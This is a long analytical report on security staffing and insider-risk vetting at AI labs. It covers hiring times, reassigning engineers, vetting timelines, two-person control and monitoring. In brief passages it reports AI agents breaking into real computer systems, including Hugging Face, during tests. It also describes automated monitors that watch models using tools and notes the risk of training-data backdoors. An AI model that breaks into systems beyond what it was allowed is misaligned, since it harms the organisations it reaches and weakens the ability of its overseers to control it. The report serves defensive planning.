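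A lab can't learn much from these figures about the supply of counterintelligence specialists, because most of the 5.5 million workers do other jobs, such as patching servers or checking compliance. The figures are more useful for judging the supply of security engineers. If other employers are advertising fewer jobs and some are laying people off, a lab that pays well should be able to hire competent engineers, though perhaps not ones who have defended a network against China.

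### How long hiring takes

Filling an ordinary security job often takes several months. In a 2025 survey by ISACA, another professional body, 38% of respondents said entry-level hiring took three to six months, and 39% said the same of more senior posts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions* also reports that half of the organisations struggled to keep staff.

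Senior specialists take longer to hire. The SANS Institute found in 2026 that 55% of senior hires took six months or more, and that expert roles were the hardest to fill. These surveys cover all kinds of employers. An AI lab can offer more money than most of them, which should speed up hiring, but it also wants rarer experience. Nobody seems to have published hiring times for the labs.

Staff also leave. In a 2025 survey, 75% of respondents expected to stay with their employer for the next year, but only 66% for two years (ISC2 (2025)). At that rate, a lab with 30 security specialists should plan to replace perhaps ten within two years. When an insider-risk analyst leaves, the lab can also lose knowledge that her replacement won't have, such as which engineers normally move large files at night.

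### Moving engineers from other work

A lab can avoid the hiring wait for some jobs by reassigning engineers it already employs. In early April 2026, Anthropic began an effort that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also switched to safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features. Anthropic described the effort in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published on 31 August after its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The effort had begun months before Anthropic disclosed those incidents.

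Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent three months each, they put in about 37 years of work. A newly hired team of 20 would need almost two years to do as much, not counting the months needed to hire them.

OpenAI did something similar in August, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a single source in the Reuters investigation that NDTV carried. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, but its *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint, possibly part of the same effort, that involved more than 250 people from across the company. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

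Product engineers can do this work quickly because they built many of the systems and know which permissions nobody uses. At Anthropic, the company-wide effort reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the weights, and blocked outbound traffic from the computing clusters by default. Both changes make insider theft harder, and engineers can make them without understanding the methods of a foreign intelligence service.

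Almost half of the respondents to ISACA's survey (2025) said that most of their security staff had come from other kinds of work. But only 29% of organisations were training other employees to move into security, down from 41% a year before. The main obstacle to training may be time rather than money. In an ISC2 (2026) survey of managers at large organisations, 73% reported bigger security training budgets, but 53% named time and scheduling as the main barrier.

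Experience matters more once the tools are running. A product engineer could probably build an alert for bulk copying in a week. When the alert goes off, someone has to decide whether to question the employee or watch him quietly, how to keep the evidence usable in court, and when to call the FBI. Questioning a spy too early gives him time to destroy files, and a wrong accusation could ruin an innocent employee's career.

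Inexperienced staff can also overlook a whole area. Anthropic says its spring effort missed the tests that outside companies ran on its models, where the incidents later came to light. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached internal Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic told Reuters that the data accessed included some business contacts and basic account records. The 150 engineers' work may still have been useful, but it didn't fix every weakness.

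Reassigning engineers can also create an insider risk. Those who repair the access system may need permission to change it, so a lab that moves 150 people at once could briefly enlarge the group it most needs to vet.

### Can AI systems do the work instead?

AI systems already do a large part of some security jobs. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman writes that AI now does the first review of almost all the company's security alerts. People handle the cases that need judgement and remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions.

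During its security sprint, OpenAI used its Codex agents to look for software flaws, test whether they were real and write fixes. The agents identified 37% of the reported flaws as duplicates. They reproduced 19.5% of the findings on a running system, and OpenAI puts the false-positive rate among those at 0.81%. Engineers later had to undo 0.53% of the fixes.

If these figures are right, the agents saved people a lot of checking. But OpenAI sells the tools and measured the results itself. It also doesn't estimate how many flaws the agents missed, the ones an attacker would care about most.

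Other employers report smaller gains. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, 49% of organisations said AI had reduced time spent on manual analysis, but only 16% had cut staff. Many have yet to automate much. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 37% of ISACA's European respondents used AI to automate threat detection.

AI also creates work for security staff, who have to check its output. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. About two-thirds had spent more time over the past year deciding whether to trust AI recommendations, and 63% had spent more time reviewing AI output. Their caution seems reasonable, since 89% had seen an AI recommendation lead to an incorrect outcome at their organisation.

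A lab has extra work because it must protect itself from its own AI agents as well as its employees. Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents outgrew its older methods of access control and monitoring. The agents have accounts and permissions, like employees, and someone has to decide what each one may access.

At OpenAI, an automated monitor now watches strong models whenever they use tools during training and testing. If it flags something, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Keeping one person on duty around the clock to handle these alerts takes at least five people. A lab could give this work to engineers on the affected teams, but that would take them away from other work.

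In the spring, Anthropic's automated checks flagged faulty training environments faster than people could filter or fix them, and in some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Those warnings concerned training quality, not theft, but an analyst who has cleared 500 loyal employees could easily dismiss a correct warning about the next employee.

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warns that AI also helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster, so defenders have to fix them sooner. AI therefore gives engineers more work as well as making them more productive, and it's not clear which effect is larger.

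There is much less evidence that AI can replace the people who deal with human spies. AI can search a year of logs for odd patterns or translate a Chinese company register. It can also test a software flaw by trying to exploit it, as OpenAI's agents did, but it has no similar way to check whether an employee is lying about a trip to Dubai. A manager who has to suspend that employee will also want a person to explain why.

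Automation may reduce the future supply of specialists by eliminating jobs in which people learn what an attack looks like. Among organisations where AI had changed security roles, 32% reported reductions among security analysts and 22% among incident responders, according to the SANS Institute. In an ISC2 survey, 56% of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff, but 53% thought it was creating new entry-level openings.

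### Is the real limit what managers choose to do?

A company that hasn't made security a priority can use a shortage of specialists as an excuse. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had raised concerns with its leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about how easily China could infiltrate the company.

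Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied to Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show that the programme is working.

The sprints support the critics. If OpenAI's staff could close 53 urgent issues in one day, those issues can't have been waiting for a rare specialist. The latest models may have only just found some of them, but OpenAI says it also gathered existing findings into a shared backlog. Before April, Anthropic had the engineers to reduce access to its weights, but they were building product features.

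Salary isn't a serious obstacle for the leading labs either. Even at $500,000 each, Anthropic's 33 counterintelligence hires would cost about $16.5 million a year, roughly a fifth of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. Slower research is a larger burden, and hiring more specialists doesn't remove it.

Many other companies have the same problem and less money. Only 56% of ISACA's respondents in 2025 thought their board prioritised security. In the 2026 survey, 56% of European respondents said their teams were understaffed and 55% said they were underfunded. *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* (Shepherd, 2026) describes boards that acknowledge the importance of security but don't pay for it. Security staff have a reason to say their budgets are too small, but SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets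 Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) also reports that budgets have barely grown.

Executives can also ignore the specialists they have. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think the company lost secrets. Nvidia had hired 16 counterintelligence staff that year, but Lavinder told Reuters, "Security teams don't have a veto." Aernout Reijmer, a former head of security at ASML, guessed that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive.

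For engineering work, the labs' priorities explain the delay better than a shortage of specialists does. Both labs made rapid progress once their leaders decided to reassign staff. This explanation is weaker for counterintelligence, because a product engineer can't become an experienced specialist in three months. Yet Anthropic more than doubled its hiring of counterintelligence specialists in a year, so some were available to a lab that looked for them and paid enough.

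A lab can tell which limit applies from its own vacancies. If it approved 40 security jobs and has filled 15 after six months of serious recruiting, the limit is the supply of specialists. If it approved 15 and filled them all, the limit is the number of jobs its managers approved.

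## How much delay do these pipelines cause, and what shortens it?

A hypothetical AI lab with 5,000 employees that starts with no vetting staff might need two and a half years to check everyone who can reach its model weights. If it first removed most of those people's access, it might finish in ten months. Both figures rest mostly on guesses, but the gap is large enough that removing access first would still be faster under quite different guesses.

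The difference between the slow and fast timelines could determine whether the protection arrives in time. The SL5 Task Force thinks AI systems will probably automate AI research before labs reach SL5, unless something changes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reports that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A lab that started in December 2026 would finish vetting in June 2029 on the slow timeline and in October 2027 on the fast one.

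### One lab's timeline

In earlier examples, only 30 people at the invented lab could copy the weights. Suppose instead that the lab hasn't restricted access yet, and 1,000 people hold weight-access roles. The timeline uses these assumptions:

- Ten investigators each close four deep checks a month, or about one a week.
- The lab needs four months to hire the investigators and one month to have an outside firm vet them.
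- Engineers need three months to cut the 1,000 roles to 200.
- 30% of the people in these roles are not US citizens, so they can't normally get a clearance.
- A Top Secret clearance takes eight months, the current average for company staff.
- The government agrees to investigate people who handle commercial weights, which it doesn't do today, and the lab already has a facility clearance.

Only the eight months comes from published data, and the 30% is a guess.

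The time private vetting takes, in months, is the number of roles divided by the number of checks the team completes each month. Ten investigators complete 40 checks a month, so vetting 1,000 roles takes 25 months and vetting 200 takes five.

| Route | Checks start | Checks take | Finished | People the route can't cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, 1,000 roles | Month 5 | 25 months | Month 30 | None |
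| Private, 200 roles | Month 5 | 5 months | Month 10 | None |
| Government, 1,000 roles | Month 0 | About 8 months | Month 8 | 300 |
| Government, 200 roles | Month 3 | About 8 months | Month 11 | 60 |

Government vetting takes about as long for 1,000 people as for 200, because even 1,000 cases are under 1% of the Top Secret investigations the government does in a year. Private vetting takes longer with each person added. Counting only the checks, both routes take eight months for 320 roles. The lab's own investigators are faster only below that number, though the government may not take the cases at all.

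But eight months is an average, so many of the lab's cases would take longer. The lab would also have to decide what to do about the 60 or 300 people who aren't citizens. If it replaced them with citizens, and hiring took six months, the replacements would get their clearances more than a year after the lab began recruiting. The lab's ten investigators would need six weeks to vet the 60 privately.

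### Which assumption matters most

| Change to the assumptions | Months for 1,000 roles | Months for 200 roles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 |
| 20 investigators instead of ten | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Two checks a month each instead of four | 50 | 10 |
| One check in ten leads to an equally long inquiry | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| 15% of role holders leave each year and the lab replaces them | 30 | 5.2 |
| The five months of hiring and vetting investigators count too | 30 | 10 |

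Halving the number of roles that need checks would shorten the checking time as much as doubling the number of investigators or their speed. The lab has most control over the number of roles, which engineers may be able to cut from 1,000 to 200 in a few months. Finishing all 1,000 checks in five months would take 50 investigators, and the lab would have to find them. With only 200 roles to check, hiring the investigators takes as long as the checks.

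The table also leaves out repeat checks, which can stop the larger lab from ever finishing its first checks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires a repeat every 13 months for the most sensitive staff. If the lab applied that interval to all 1,000 people, it would have checked 520 of them when the first repeats fell due. From then on, 40 repeats would fall due each month, which is the most the team can do. If repeats took as long as first checks and the lab did them on time, the other 480 people would never get a first check. With 200 roles, repeats would take up less than half of the team's time.

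Growth also adds to the backlog. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that the leading labs have added thousands of employees quickly and that staff often move between them. If the 1,000 roles grew by half in a year, the team would receive about 42 new cases a month and fall further behind.

### What has to happen before what

A lab has to vet its investigators before anyone else, because they will read about colleagues' debts, relatives and affairs. A new team can't vet itself, so the lab could use an outside firm or hire former government investigators who have already been vetted once.

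Restricting access takes engineers rather than investigators, so the lab can start the same day, though those engineers should be among the first vetted. Outsiders can do some of the work. On 2 November, OpenAI announced a security sprint with Cathedral Systems, a start-up that had said days earlier that it had hacked Anthropic. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. OpenAI gets scarce skills without a long hiring process, but it has to decide how much to show people who work for another company.

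The lab also has to check people who are already doing the job. A nuclear plant keeps new workers out until every check is finished. If the hypothetical lab did the same with all 1,000 people, they would wait an average of 12.5 months after the checks began, and the lab would lose roughly 1,040 person-years of work with the weights. With 200 people, it would lose about 42 person-years, still more than most managers would accept. In practice, the lab would probably make new arrivals wait and let existing staff keep working under supervision.

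A lab can sometimes cut off everyone's access to a model at once. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved and closed it to researchers. But that model was a research prototype the company never meant to release. Doing the same to a model that customers use every day would be much harder.

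### Giving fewer people access

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had to tighten its protections against insiders in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance who had administered its computer systems, copied about 1.5 million documents. In a Reuters report carried by VOA, NSA official Richard Ledgett described 41 measures the agency was taking in response, including two-person control wherever someone could reach data and more frequent screening for administrators.

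That summer the agency quickly removed privileged access, the extra permissions needed to run and configure systems, from an unknown number of users. They had until September to explain by email why they needed it back. This suggests that a lab could realistically remove access and decide who gets it back within three months.

The reduction didn't last. The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the measures in 2016 and found that the number of privileged users had risen steadily once people could reapply. The agency couldn't say how many had lost access, because it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to count them. It also lacked a reliable count of staff who were allowed to move data on removable drives. It made them all reapply in early 2014, counted the applications, and reported a reduction from an earlier total that was a guess. The number of approved staff then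 grew for the next year.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes the same audit more favourably, noting that the NSA cut the number of system administrators and introduced tiers that limited what each could do. Both accounts can be true if the agency removed permissions people didn't need and later approved too many new requests. In its reply to the auditors, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said that its needs changed daily.

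An AI lab should expect the same drift, because its needs also change quickly. If managers at the invented lab approved ten extra people a month, the 200 roles would become 320 within a year, and the investigators would have three more months of work. The lab can slow this by recording the number before the cut, reporting it every month, and making permissions expire. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) suggested granting administrators privileges for a single task and revoking them afterwards.

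Cutting the number of people with access also slows some researchers down. Many can query a model through an interface that never shows them the weights, and Nevo proposes such interfaces with limits on how much data can pass through. But people who train or fine-tune a model, or study its internal workings, need direct access to the weights. If they make up most of the 1,000, the lab may not be able to cut the number to 200. Even if it can, researchers who lose access still know the training methods.

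### Two people, one of them vetted

Two-person approval lets a lab get some protection before it has vetted everyone. The SL5 standard requires only one of the two approvers to be a top-tier custodian, so the invented lab could check 30 custodians first. At 40 checks a month, this takes about three weeks, or six weeks if each check takes ten working days. From about month six, the other 170 people could keep working as long as one of the 30 approved each sensitive operation.

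This form of provisional access shortens the wait for basic protection from ten months to about six. If each of the 170 people needed a custodian for two hours a week, the total would be 340 hours, more than a quarter of the custodians' working time. The burden would shrink as the investigators cleared another 40 people a month.

The lab can enforce the rule with cryptography, by splitting a key so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. It still needs a plan for emergencies, because the rule could delay the repair if a server is leaking data at night and only one authorised person is awake. If the lab lets one person override the rule, somebody else should review every override the next day.

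Two-person control also depends on the second person paying attention. The Inspector General found that the NSA had only partly introduced two-person control for data centres and machine rooms. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Someone who entered with a colleague might have been able to reach a machine if the colleague was distracted for a moment. Similarly, an approver who gets 50 routine requests a day may stop reading them.

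### Vetting the riskiest roles first

Checking the 30 custodians first makes sense even without two-person approval. Government agencies likewise already sort their own national security posts into three levels by the damage their holders could do, under eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*.

Suppose the 30 custodians account for 60% of the damage that the 200 people could do. The lab would take three months to cover 60% of the possible damage if it checked people in random order, but three weeks if it checked the custodians first. It wouldn't have to buy anything extra, but someone must rank the jobs, and managers may argue about the ranking because higher-ranked jobs bring more intrusive questions.

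The ranking can also be wrong, because an executive's assistant who never works with the weights may know which engineer has money trouble. If the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan are true, he needed access only to a meeting room.

### Borrowing trust from elsewhere

Constantin reported that labs have been recruiting from US intelligence agencies, whose staff the government has already investigated. This helps most at the start. If the lab could fill its ten investigator posts with such people in two months instead of five, the 200-role timeline would end in month seven. But the lab can't see the government's files, so it would still have to do at least a short check of its own. Few former officials could do the work of a researcher who trains models.

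Nuclear workers can move quickly between plants because one plant can accept another's vetting results. A similar arrangement between AI labs would help with turnover but not with the first queue, because there would be no earlier results to accept. At 15% turnover, the 200 roles produce 30 new cases a year. Even if another lab had already vetted a quarter of these people and investigators could skip their checks entirely, the investigators would save less than a week a year.

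### Watching people who haven't been checked

Monitoring can start before vetting, so it covers people still waiting to be vetted. It may also protect better than vetting against an insider who copies files, as Linwei Ding did. But it takes analysts' time and does little to stop a researcher from describing a method to someone.

Catching that kind of leak depends on colleagues rather than software. Mint describes a training scenario at OpenAI in which a friendly parent at a San Francisco playground, who keeps asking about an employee's work, turns out to be a spy. An employee who recognises and reports such an approach gives the security team information that logs and background checks would not contain. The lab can run this training in its first month.

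Administrators can often alter logs. Route Fifty also points out that organisations tend to read logs only after an incident. A lab can send copies to a system that its administrators don't control, but then it needs trustworthy people to run that system. The NSA, which has far more experience of this than any AI lab, hadn't fully set up technology to monitor its privileged users three years after the Snowden leaks.

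### If technology prevents theft, why vet anyone?

Some engineers would say that good enough technical limits make an employee's loyalty irrelevant. The SL5 standard physically limits how fast data can leave the most protected part of the network. At a limit of one megabit a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about six months, during which someone should notice. With two-person approval as well, no employee could take the model alone, whatever their debts or foreign contacts.

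This argument is right about most staff. A researcher who can only send questions to a model through a slow, monitored connection probably doesn't need a deep background check. Exempting 800 people saves the hypothetical lab 20 months.

Technical limits on data transfers don't protect against the people who run them, because those people choose the speed, install the hardware, and approve exceptions. The standard itself creates one of these jobs, because transfers too large for the connection have to travel on encrypted drives that someone must handle. Snowden was a system administrator. Nevo argues for strong technical limits but also expects that some key staff may still be able to undermine security on their own.

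Limits also weaken unless someone maintains them. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, three people said that OpenAI staff often modified the sandboxes used to test new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly, but each review adds work for people the company has to trust.

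Slow outbound connections do less to stop sabotage than theft, because an engineer can plant a backdoor in the training data without taking anything out of the building. A second reviewer might catch the change, if the reviewer understands the code and isn't working for the same people as the engineer.

Nevo proposes testing defences by giving government attack teams an insider's login and seeing how far they get. A lab could run a smaller version with its own staff. If testers with a researcher's account can't copy or change the weights, the lab has some reason to leave researchers out of the deep checks. If testers with an administrator's account can do either, the lab knows to vet administrators first.
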